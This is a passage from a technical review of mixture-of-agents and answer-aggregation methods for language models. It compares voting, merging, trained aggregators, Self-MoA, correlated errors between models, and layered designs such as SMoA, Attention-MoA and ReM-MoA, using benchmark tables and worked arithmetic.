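| Solver | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

On GSM8K, the judge chose a wrong answer in 10.4% of the cases where the majority was right, and the right answer in 6.7% of the cases where only a minority was right. It would beat voting only if right minorities were more than about one and a half times as common as right majorities. The solver would need two right minorities for every three right majorities, and AgentAuditor only one for every 24. The AMC results should carry less weight because the percentages are consistent with as few as 55 minority cases, and because the judge and the solver rank in the opposite order there for no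 obvious reason.

Yang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models preferring the more popular branch. A model that can see how many members support each branch may do this even when the popular branch has weaker evidence. They trained their auditor on pairs of branches, one right and one wrong, and varied which had more support so that the auditor couldn't rely on the count to find the right one. Across four multi-agent systems, AgentAuditor's average score was 2.7 to 3.6 points higher than voting's.

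Merging can also recover a correct answer that was outvoted, even without special training. In *PoTRE* (2026), four agents answered each task. When wrong answers outvoted the right one, the merging step still produced the right answer in 22% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the average was 29% across several quite different instructions, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a particular prompt.

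An aggregator may also pick a correct minority answer because it is stronger than the proposers and can solve the problem alone, in which case the proposers may add nothing. Ma and Zhang let a helper model overrule a weaker model's vote when at least five of the helper's eight responses agreed on another answer, and also tried stricter thresholds. When the weaker model was an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, the pair did worse at every threshold than a vote over the helper's eight responses alone. Checking the vote with programs was more useful. When the original model wrote eight programs and at least six returned the same new answer, overruling the vote corrected 2.6 wrong answers per hundred cases and made no correct answer wrong.

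### Training the aggregator

Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained Qwen3-1.7B as an aggregator instead of relying on a prompt alone. They took about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers, sampled 128 solutions to each and divided these into sets of eight. The model read a set and wrote a merged solution, which earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning then made outputs like the rewarded ones more likely.

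Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of training sets. Zhao and colleagues call a set of answers hard if its most common answer is wrong. Training on hard sets alone gave 64.2% on AIME 2024, barely better than no training (63.6%). Keeping every easy set gave 66.2%, and keeping half as many easy sets as hard ones gave 70.7%. With only hard sets, the model rarely earned a reward, and with too many easy ones, it had little practice at recovering correct answers that only a minority gave.

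| Method, with eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Voting | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Merging, untrained | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Merging, trained | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| At least one of the eight is right | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Without training, merging was no better than voting overall, which fits Farmanfarmaian's results. The trained version (AggLM) beat voting on all four competitions. Its advantage was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and it roughly matched voting when most of the solutions agreed. Extra mathematics practice doesn't explain the gain, because training the original model further on solving the same problems changed its scores only a little. AggLM also beat voting when it merged solutions from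 the larger Qwen3-8B, scoring 53.0% to voting's 44.6% on HMMT 2024.

In *Learning to Refine* (2025), a trained 7B model was right 60.2% of the time when only one of four candidate answers was right, compared with 18.8% for voting. When all four were wrong, the model still found the right answer 5.9% of the time.

Such recoveries may come from solving the problem afresh rather than from recombining the drafts. Zhao and colleagues print an example in which all eight solutions were wrong and the aggregator correctly answered 510. They describe it as combining useful strategies from the drafts, but the printed reasoning reads at least partly like a fresh solution. It reaches 510, mentions that the drafts gave other answers, shifts towards 508 and then returns to 510. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes similar recoveries from sets of long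 agent runs that had all failed. Without a fresh attempt for comparison, neither example shows where the right answer came from.

One model can learn both to solve problems and to merge answers. A version of AggLM trained to do both scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, nearly the same as the separate aggregator. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains a single model to merge its own current drafts, so that its training drafts resemble those it will merge in use.

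### Merging in many rounds

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, kept the plain prompt and repeated the merge. One model writes N = 16 solutions. To produce each of the 16 solutions in the next round, the model merges K = 4 drawn at random from the current round. After ten rounds, the method returns one solution at random. This is close to an MoA with the same model in every place, except that each member reads only a random sample of the previous layer, which keeps the solutions from becoming alike too quickly.

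With Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, ten rounds of merging scored 73.2% on AIME 2025. A vote over 160 answers, which took about as many model calls, scored 68.3%, and a single merge scored 56.5%. On HMMT 2025, ten rounds scored 47.6%, a single merge 36.2% and voting 35.0%. Voting did slightly better on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. With Gemini 3 Flash, the merging method raised the score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 37.8% to 59.3%.

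The rounds seem to spread right answers more than they create them. On the mathematics tests, the share of problems with at least one right solution among the 16 stayed roughly level, while the average accuracy of the solutions rose towards that share. A right answer that starts in the minority can therefore spread to the whole group. On a programming test, the share fell by 6% to 8%, so merging also permanently removed some right answers.

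Venkatraman and colleagues then trained the 4B model further. After ordinary reinforcement learning on solving problems alone, the recursive method did worse on four of five tests than it had with the original model. It did better than with the original model on four of the five when the training also included sets of drafts to merge.

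## Diversity, quality and shared errors

The argument for mixing models is that they make different mistakes, so one draft often gets right what another gets wrong, and the aggregator can separate the good material from the bad. A mixture should therefore do better than its best member.

Both premises can fail. Models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, and an aggregator may rely on the wrong draft. Even if both premises are partly true, the conclusion may not follow, because a mixture also includes drafts from weaker models. A developer who can generate six drafts could take all six from the best model, so a mixture has to beat both that system and a single answer.

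### The original comparison

Wang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0 to compare drafts from different models with drafts that all came from one model. Qwen1.5-110B was the aggregator and merged the drafts once. The scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Number of drafts | From different models | From one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 61.3% | 56.7% |

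With six drafts, the mixture led by 4.6 points, and Wang and colleagues concluded that using more proposers and using different ones both help. They describe the scores as rising steadily with the number of drafts, although the mixture's score dips between two and three. The second draft added 11 of the 13.5 points of improvement.

The weakness of this test is the choice of the single model. Wang and colleagues do not name it, as Li and colleagues point out, but it was almost certainly Qwen1.5-110B, whose drafts also led to exactly 56.7% in the test of each model as a proposer. WizardLM's drafts led to 63.8% in that test, and the average over the six models was 57.4%. The six-model mixture therefore beat a typical proposer by about four points but lost to the best one by 2.5, so the original paper already contained evidence against the idea that a mixture beats its best member.

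### Six drafts from the best model

A February 2025 study by Li and colleagues at Princeton focused on this comparison. They kept Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator but replaced the drafts from six different models with six drafts from WizardLM. This setup, called Self-MoA, scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for their two-layer mixture of six models.

The gap of 6.6 points is probably an overestimate. It is only 2.5 points in Wang and colleagues' figures, though both teams found the single-model version better.

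Self-MoA's 65.7% is also close to the 65.1% of the original three-layer mixture, whose score varied by about 0.6 points between runs. Self-MoA's main advantage over that system is that it makes seven calls instead of thirteen and, assuming 500-token answers as before, handles about a quarter of the tokens. On MT-Bench, Self-MoA scored 9.13, between the two-layer mixture's 9.06 and the three-layer mixture's 9.25.

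The winning system still contained two models, since Qwen merged WizardLM's drafts. Li and colleagues also tried systems that used one model throughout. They built one from each of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B that were then at the top of the leaderboard. One version's score rose from 76.7% to 78.5% and the other's from 72.4% to 75.0%. These gains are much smaller, but the models started from higher scores and could fit only four drafts into their context windows.

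Li and colleagues used three small models for tests with known right answers. Qwen2-7B, a general model, was the best of the three on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a coding model, was best on CRUX, which tests predicting the inputs or outputs of short Python functions. Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, was best on MATH. The team built 13 mixtures of six drafts each and had the general model merge the drafts in each mixture. For Self-MoA, they took all the drafts from the best model for the test.

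| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the test, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures on that test | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA, general model as aggregator | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Self-MoA, best model also as aggregator | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

Self-MoA beat all 13 mixtures on every test, though only by 0.1 points on MMLU. On CRUX and MATH, every mixture of six drafts also scored below a single answer from the right specialist (first row). The general model was poor at judging code and mathematics, which explains part of this loss. That weakness cannot explain the difference between the mixtures and the Self-MoA in the third row, because the same model merged the drafts in both.

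This way of choosing proposers requires the developer to know which model is best before the question arrives. Li and colleagues identified the best model from benchmark scores. But a public chat service receives a mix of questions about code, mathematics and history, and its developer may have no labelled questions for ranking the models on each kind.

### How much quality and diversity count

To explain their result, Li and colleagues measured both properties. Their measure of quality is the average accuracy of the six proposers. For diversity they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. The calculation starts with a table K that gives the similarity of every pair of answers, where 1 means identical. Dividing the table by the number of answers, n, gives a matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ that add up to 1. The score is

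VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all six answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If no two answers resemble each other at all, every eigenvalue is 1/6 and the score is 6. Two groups of three identical answers give two eigenvalues of ½ and a score of 2. The score measures variety in the text, not correctness, so six unrelated wrong answers also get a 6.

The team then varied the mixtures and the temperature, which gave about 70 combinations for each test, and fitted the equation

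t = αq + βd + γ

where t is the accuracy of the whole system, q is quality and d is diversity. They put q and d on the same scale by dividing each by its standard deviation, so α and β show how many points of accuracy go with a typical change in each.

| Test | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

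Quality mattered more than diversity on all three tests, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2. Diversity also had a clearly positive effect, and among equally good sets of proposers, the more varied ones tended to give better results. But the two usually conflict. Adding a different model often means adding a worse one, and raising the temperature makes answers more varied but less accurate.

The exact ratio depends on the models in the pool. On CRUX, the best of the three models was right 49.5% of the time and the worst 27.9%. When models differ that much, a typical change in quality is large, so its coefficient will be large too. Diversity would carry more weight in a pool of equally good models.

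The published scores also suggest that it helps if the proposers differ from the aggregator, a kind of diversity that the equation doesn't include. On MATH, the general and coding models are both 53.8% accurate, but mixtures of the mathematics and coding models scored 1.5 to 3.6 points higher than the matching mixtures of the mathematics and general models. The general model was also the aggregator, so its own drafts may have added little to what it would have written anyway. Wang and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, because Qwen1.5-110B produced better replies from the drafts of the weaker Llama-3-70B than from its own. Neither team designed an experiment to test the idea, and other differences between the models could be responsible.

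### Where mixing helped

Li and colleagues also looked for conditions that favor a mixture. They combined MMLU, CRUX and MATH into one test in which questions aren't labeled by source. The coding model had the best average on its own, and Self-MoA with six of its drafts scored 59.69%. Two of the 13 mixtures did better. Two drafts from the mathematics model with four from the coding model scored 59.86%, and three from each scored 60.04%, leads of 0.17 and 0.35 points. When the team reweighted the three tests to stop CRUX from dominating the average, the leads grew to 0.6 and 0.7 points. These gains are small for a test designed to suit mixtures, but the developer also needs less advance knowledge in this test.

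Another experiment used two general models that were almost equally good on MMLU, Qwen2-7B at 66.2% and Llama-3.1-8B at 66.4%. With Qwen as the aggregator, six Qwen drafts gave 69.0%, six Llama drafts gave 71.3%, and three of each gave 70.7%. Li and colleagues count this as another win for Self-MoA, but a developer could hardly have told from the models' own scores, 0.2 points apart, which one to choose. The mixture scored about half a point below the better choice and 1.7 points above the worse one, so it limits the loss from choosing wrongly.

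The same pair helped in Self-MoA-Seq, a sequential version for sets of drafts too large for the aggregator's context window. In each round, the aggregator merges three copies of the best answer so far with three new drafts, and the result goes into the next round. Repeating the current answer makes the aggregator give it more weight. In tests with 6 to 30 drafts from one model, the sequential version did as well as merging all the drafts at once, or slightly better. Adding more drafts did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

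The team took 30 drafts from Qwen2-7B, then added drafts from a second model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which is as skilled as Qwen, raised accuracy on MMLU by about two points. Adding DeepSeek-Coder, which scores about five points lower than Qwen on that test, reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

Two later papers found much the same. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) tested systems built from models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. A two-layer system with three large proposers scored 70.1%, while a four-layer system with three large and two small proposers scored 67.5% despite using more computation. The extra layers make this an imperfect test of the small models' effect.

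*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) compares a mixture of all seven or eight available models with the best single proposer. The mixture was 1.8 to 7.6 points worse on three datasets and 1.5 points better on the fourth. Searching for proposers that complement one another reduced these losses, and the resulting mixtures beat the best single proposer on two of the four datasets, by 0.9 and 1.6 points.

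### What a correlated vote is worth

These results leave open whether different models really err differently. The question is easiest to study with voting, where the arithmetic is simple.

Suppose three members each answer 80% of questions correctly and err independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or 89.6%, nearly ten points above each member. If the three always fail on the same questions, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and two of the members add nothing.

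Most real teams are somewhere in between. Let r be the correlation between two members' errors, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors on exactly the same questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič use a formula from survey statistics to convert r into an effective group size. If each member's error has variance σ², the average of N members has variance

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

An independent group of size M would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives

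M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Six members with r = 0.6 therefore count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent members. As N grows, M approaches 1/r, so even a very large group with this correlation counts as fewer than 1.67 independent members.

| Correlation r | 3 members | 6 members | 15 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 15 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
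| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula describes the variance of an average, but the accuracy of a vote also depends on how the errors overlap. In one case, the three members all give the same answer on a random 60% of questions and err independently on the rest. Then r is 0.6 and the vote is right on 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 89.6% = 83.8% of questions, so the gain from voting falls from 9.6 points to 3.8.

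Fortuna and Bertalanič measured r on five question sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and science. For repeated samples from one model, r ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across 13 open models, so thirty samples were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent members. Here r measures how consistently a model gets each question right or wrong. A model that always succeeds on some questions and always fails on the others has r = 1, so sampling it again cannot help.

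Different models had less correlated errors, but five of them were still worth only about two independent models. Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all from different developers, had an r of 0.54 and counted as 1.58 independent members. The five-model team that Fortuna and Bertalanič's search selected most often had an r of 0.37 and counted as 2.01.

The mixed teams' errors were less correlated, but the teams still did not outperform their best members. The selected team's vote was right 83.2% of the time, 22 points above its average member and 3.6 points below its strongest, gpt-oss-20b. The vote of the five smaller models was 7.8 points above their average and 2.5 points below their best. The effective group size does not account for skill, and a plain vote gives the weakest member's answer the same weight as the strongest member's.

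Sampling one model at a higher temperature does not replace adding a second model. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made the model's errors less correlated and increased the number of questions with at least one right answer among thirty samples. The accuracy of the vote did not change, because the extra variety consisted mostly of more wrong answers.

Mixing did beat the best member on another kind of task, rough numerical estimates known as Fermi problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič scored each estimate by how many powers of ten it was from the reference value, and combined estimates by taking their geometric mean. Combining one answer from each of the five smaller models gave an average error of 1.45, compared with 1.95 for a typical member and 1.80 for the best one. The typical error therefore fell from a factor of about 63 for the best member to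 a factor of about 28. One model's estimate can be too high and another's too low, so averaging cancels part of both errors, which can't happen with two wrong options in a multiple-choice question. The benchmark contains some absurd reference values, which inflate all the errors. Also, a formula did the averaging, so an aggregator that reads the same estimates may not do as well.

### Different models, the same wrong answers

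Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied shared mistakes on a much larger scale. They took every pair of models on two public leaderboards, found the questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|
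| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair agreed more often than chance predicts. Models from the same company agreed more than others did, as did models with the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and, where known, size. A mixture made by picking the strongest model from each developer may therefore have members with more mistakes in common than weaker models would have.

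A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

The 60% figure that Kim and colleagues report for Helm should not be used as the correlation r in the formula for effective group size. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas r measures whether they fail on the same questions. Two models that fail together only by chance (r = 0) could still choose the same wrong answer every time they do, and models that fail on exactly the same questions (r = 1) might always choose different wrong answers.

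The members of an MoA can fail on the same questions, leaving no draft with the right answer. If they also choose the same wrong answer, the aggregator reads several drafts that appear to confirm one another. Wrong drafts that disagree are less dangerous, because a single right answer is easier to notice among them.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. On questions that some models missed, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

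Manrique and colleagues blame the vote's poor result on correlated errors, but unequal skill is probably part of the cause. The weakest model scored 57.7% and the average was about 75%, so the vote was well above a typical member, much as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams. A vote among only the four strongest models would help separate the two causes, but Manrique and colleagues do not report one.

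The 98.4% is also weaker evidence than Manrique and colleagues take it to be. They conclude from it that the group "knows" the answer and that no unsupervised method of combining answers can recover it. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions, so a right answer among 15 responses is weak evidence that any model knew it. The gap between 84.3% and 98.4% is an upper limit on what better aggregation could gain, and the real gain is likely to be much smaller.

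In this study, the similarity between models' answers was related more to their skill than to their origin. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this similarity is unavoidable, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Even so, different brand names are a poor guide to diversity, and a developer would have to compare the models' mistakes on real questions to judge it.

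### Whether the aggregator can find the better draft

Even when one member has the right answer, the mixture benefits only if the aggregator recognizes it. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that this ability decides whether diversity helps, and express it as a simple model. Let M be the average quality of the drafts, O the quality from always choosing the best draft, and B the quality of the best single model. A selector of quality s, where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means always choosing the best draft, produces

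Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M

A diverse team beats the best model when Q is greater than B, which happens when s is above the threshold

s* = (B − M) / (O − M)

For example, if the drafts average 60 points, the best model scores 70 and a perfect selector would score 85, then s* is 10/25 = 0.4. The selector must recover at least 40% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. Adding a weak member lowers M, which makes the selector's task harder unless that member also raises O by often being right when the others are wrong.

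The formula also applies to published results, with a system's final score in place of Q. For example, *The Avengers* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models of about seven billion parameters on 15 datasets, both separately and as an MoA. The last two columns are calculated from the reported scores.

| System | Average member | Best member | At least one member right | Combined score | s needed | s achieved |
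|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MoA of ten | 50.0 | 60.9 | 83.7 | 56.7 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Manrique and colleagues, vote of 15 | 74.6 | 90.5 | 98.4 | 84.3 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

In both cases, combining the answers closed part of the gap, but the best single model alone closed more of it. The comparison put the MoA at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues scored each single model after a vote over ten of its own samples. They also attribute the MoA's weak result to small models' limited context windows and difficulty following instructions. Restricting the mixture to the three best models for each dataset raised its score to 60.2, still slightly below the best member's overall average.

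Maryanskyy and colleagues tested their model on 42 tasks, with a single Claude Opus answer as the baseline. When a judge chose the best draft from a diverse team, the win rate against the baseline was 81%. It was 51% when the same kind of judge chose from three Opus drafts, and 18% when the diverse team's drafts were merged in the style of an MoA. They conclude that the disagreement over mixing comes from how the drafts are combined, because merging wastes the best draft, which choosing would preserve.

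There are good reasons to doubt that merging is this bad. When fully independent judges evaluated the answers, the order of the methods stayed almost the same, but the win rates fell by 53% to 67%. Maryanskyy and colleagues attribute the drop partly to circularity, because judging was used both to choose the drafts and to score them. Their model also assumes that repeated drafts from one model are equally good, so a selector gains nothing by choosing among them. This conflicts with Fortuna and Bertalanič's finding that more samples from one model often include a right answer that a single sample misses.

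They also claim that neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues varied the way of combining drafts, but both did. Wang and colleagues compared merging drafts with choosing one, and merging did better. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of team with an aggregator that returned the response most consistent with the others instead of writing a merged one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the six-model team scored 53.8% and the single-model WizardLM team scored 60.2%, a lead of 6.4 points, which is almost the same as with merging. The most consistent response isn't necessarily the best, so a better selector might still have favored the mixture, but changing the method doesn't automatically make diversity an advantage.

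An aggregator can give more weight to better drafts if it is competent at the task. Li and colleagues repeated their regression with measures of quality that emphasized the strongest proposers. On MMLU, where the aggregator was the best of the three models, the share of variation explained rose from 77% to as much as 90%. On MATH, where the aggregator was much weaker than the specialist, the same change lowered that share. The aggregator could probably recognize and rely on the better drafts on MMLU but not on MATH.

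Results on weak members may also conflict because some systems can ignore weak drafts more easily than others. Maryanskyy and colleagues found that adding Claude Haiku, a cheaper and weaker model, to a strong team raised the team's win rate when a judge chose among the drafts. They had not planned this analysis and call the result exploratory. A judge can discard Haiku's draft when it is bad and use it when it is the best, whereas an aggregator that reads every draft may include some of the bad material in its answer.

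Another option is routing. Zhang and colleagues sorted questions into 64 groups by meaning, recorded which of their ten models did best in each group, and sent each new question to the best model for its group. With a vote over ten samples from that model, this router averaged 70.5 on the 15 datasets, compared with 56.7 for the MoA and 60.9 for the best single model. Like Self-MoA, routing requires knowing in advance which model is best, but for each kind of question. Zhang and colleagues learned this from labelled examples that made up 70% of each dataset, and many developers will have far fewer.

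## Depth, connections and memory between layers

In the original design, every member reads every answer from the previous layer and no answers from earlier layers. This makes prompts long and can make the answers more and more alike, because all the members of a layer work from the same references. A good solution from the first layer also does not reach the third layer unless a member of the second repeats it. Later variants change which answers go forward, whether members of a layer comment on each other's work, how far back a member can read, or which members run.

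### How deep the plain design can go

*ReM-MoA* tested the plain design with one to nine layers, not counting the aggregator. Each layer had three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, its coding version and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B was also the aggregator. The table gives the percentage of correct results on five tests. MMLU-redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

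| Full layers | Model calls | MATH | MMLU-redux | Formal logic | CRUX | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 44.2 | 54.0 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 68.5 | 59.8 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 76.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 70.0 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 57.5 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 67.8 | 55.8 | 48.8 | 56.0 | 75.3 |
| 9 | 28 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 42.8 | 51.0 | 70.8 |

Scores on four of the five tests rose until the third layer and then fell by 6 to 9 points. Scores on the fifth, MMLU-redux, fell with every added layer. The nine-layer system, which makes 28 calls, scored lower on all five tests than the one-layer system, which makes four. Scores on knowledge questions may fall first because a model can recheck a step of algebra but can't work out a fact it never learned.

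The team attributes the decline to errors that build up from layer to layer, the loss of good early reasoning, and members converging on the same solution. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment measured only accuracy, so it did not test them. The results also have no error bars, and the scores change more smoothly than expected from models sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so small differences between neighboring depths are weak evidence.

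Systems with stronger members seem to lose much less from extra layers. Wen and colleagues ran the plain design on AlpacaEval 2.0 with five commercial and open models from 2025. Its length-controlled win rate was 84.6% with one full layer, 88.6% with three and 87.9% with five. The drop from three layers to five is about as large as the run-to-run variation Wang and colleagues reported for the original system, so it may not be real. But the two extra layers brought no gain and nearly doubled the number of tokens.

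### Sending fewer answers forward

An early remedy was to drop some of the answers between layers. *SMoA* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024; not the Li of the Self-MoA study) added a judge and a moderator, two models that don't answer the question themselves. After each layer, the judge picks the best k of the n answers, and only those go into the next prompt. The moderator decides whether to skip the remaining layers, based on the quality of the answers and how far they agree. Each member also gets its own role description, which is meant to keep the answers different.

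In one published example, the task was to find the probability of drawing two n's in a row, without replacement, from eleven letters that include four n's. The right answer is 4/11 × 3/10 = 6/55. Two Qwen models found it, while Mixtral answered 1/15 and DBRX answered 16/21. The judge forwarded the two right answers, and the moderator ended the process after one layer.

The main tests used four open models in each of two full layers, with k = 2. MMAU covers mathematics, tool use and code. CEB measures toxicity and stereotypes, so lower scores are better. On Just-Eval, GPT-4o rates answers out of 5. The paper gives no unit for cost. These are the results with Qwen2-72B as the base model.

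| System | MMAU | CEB | Just-Eval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MoA | 25.95 | 6.22 | 4.91 | 3.25 |
| SMoA, two of four answers go forward | 24.57 | 5.84 | 4.91 | 1.75 |
| The same without early stopping | 25.43 | 5.78 | 4.92 | 3.70 |
| SMoA, three of four | 27.85 | 5.47 | 4.92 | 1.92 |
| SMoA, all four | 26.37 | 5.68 | 4.90 | 2.11 |

The default SMoA cost 46% less than the plain design but scored 1.4 to 3.0 points lower on MMAU across all four base models. Just-Eval is not very informative here because Qwen2-72B alone already scored 4.82.

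Nearly all of the saving came from early stopping. Without it, SMoA cost more than the plain design because the judge and role descriptions add tokens. With only two full layers, stopping early just means skipping the second.

The version that dropped one answer in four had the best scores on all three benchmarks and cost 41% less than the plain design. But Li and colleagues chose this setting using the same benchmarks they report, so part of its lead may be luck. Voting over repeated samples from Qwen2-72B alone scored 27.67 on MMAU, almost the same as this version.

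These comparisons fix the number of members and layers but let the amount of computation vary. For a fairer test, the team built SMoA-Pro, a larger version that uses an amount of computation closer to plain MoA's, and concluded that SMoA balances score and computation better on MMAU.

### Comments within a layer

Attention-MoA keeps every answer but has the members correct each other. Each member answers the question, then compares its answer with every other member's, writes suggestions for that member, and reviews its own answer. The members revise their answers using the suggestions they accept, and one model merges the revised answers into a single text.

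From the second layer on, another call combines this text with the results of all earlier layers, so a good point from the first layer is still available in the fifth. The members of each new layer read one merged text instead of five separate answers.

With five members, the first layer needs 36 calls: five for answers, 25 for reviews, five for revisions and one for the merge. Wen and colleagues also describe a version that needs fewer calls because each member reviews all its peers in one. To reduce computation further, they use prefix caching, which stores the results of processing text that several prompts share.

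The main system had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 as members, and Claude also merged their outputs. The table shows tokens per question and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Design | Full layers | Tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MoA | 1 | 44,000 | 84.60% |
| Plain MoA | 3 | 287,000 | 88.56% |
| Plain MoA | 5 | 523,000 | 87.89% |
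| Attention-MoA, no caching | 1 | 285,000 | 89.48% |
| Attention-MoA, caching | 1 | 204,000 | 89.48% |
| Attention-MoA, caching | 5 | 1,189,000 | 91.15% |
| Attention-MoA, caching and early stopping | up to 5 | 1,061,000 | 90.16% |

In the headline result, the winning system scored 91.15% against 88.56% but used about four times as many tokens. At nearly equal token counts, one layer of Attention-MoA beat three layers of the plain design by 0.9 points. This modest lead suggests that comments within a layer are at least as good a use of tokens as two more plain layers. Early stopping saved 11% of the tokens but lowered the score by one point, so the best score and the token saving reported in the abstract come from different versions of the system.

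The pattern was similar with a group of smaller open models, which the team describes as having 12 to 32 billion active parameters. Attention-MoA scored 77.4% and the plain design 75.1%, each at its best depth. The choice of merging model affected scores much more than the choice between these designs. With the five large models, Attention-MoA's score fell from 91.15% to 78.33% when Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest merging model, replaced Claude.

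To find out whether the comments fix mistakes, the team had Claude compare Qwen-Max's first answers to the 805 questions with its revised ones. Claude found that 46 revisions corrected an error and another 107 were better in some other way. The team doesn't report how many revisions made an answer worse, and the comparison is not independent, because Claude helped write the suggestions.

### A memory of scored attempts

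In ReM-MoA, a reviewer model reads each layer's answers and reasoning side by side, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10 with a short explanation. The system stores all of this, and every later member receives its own selection from the whole store, with the scores attached. In a layer of three, one member reads the best and the worst attempt so far, another reads the two best, and the third reads the two worst. The bad attempts serve as warnings, and the different selections are meant to stop the members from converging. The aggregator reads selections of all three kinds.

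The *ReM-MoA* team removed parts of the design one at a time and measured the average loss over the five tests at nine layers:

- Letting members read only the previous layer cost 4.3 points.
- Giving all the members of a layer the same selection cost 2.5.
- Leaving out the reviewer's explanations cost 1.5.

The team concludes from this that performance keeps rising because members have access to earlier layers and each reads different material. But at nine layers ReM-MoA led the plain design by 18.4 points, and about 14 of those points remained without access to older layers. No version in the experiment left out the scores given to the references. The largest benefit may therefore come from telling each member which references are good, which the original prompt doesn't do.

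The default reviewer was Qwen2.5-7B without extra training. Training it on scores and explanations from GPT-5.5, which was given the correct answers while grading, raised the average at nine layers by another 2.3 points. In a separate set of five tests, a reviewer trained without examples from the benchmark being tested kept 44% of the average gain, so part of what it learned seems to carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

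### Choosing which members to call

A system can also change its links while it works on a question. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* describes DMoA, a system in which a small trained router picks the members for each layer. The router turns the question, and later the most recent answers, into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, combines this list with a record of the earlier choices and gives each of the N available members a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. A member runs if its weight is at least 1/N, but no more than K members can run.

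For example, with four members weighted 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, the threshold is 0.25, so only the first two run. A summarizer then reads their answers and either writes the final reply or continues to another layer, up to 20 layers.

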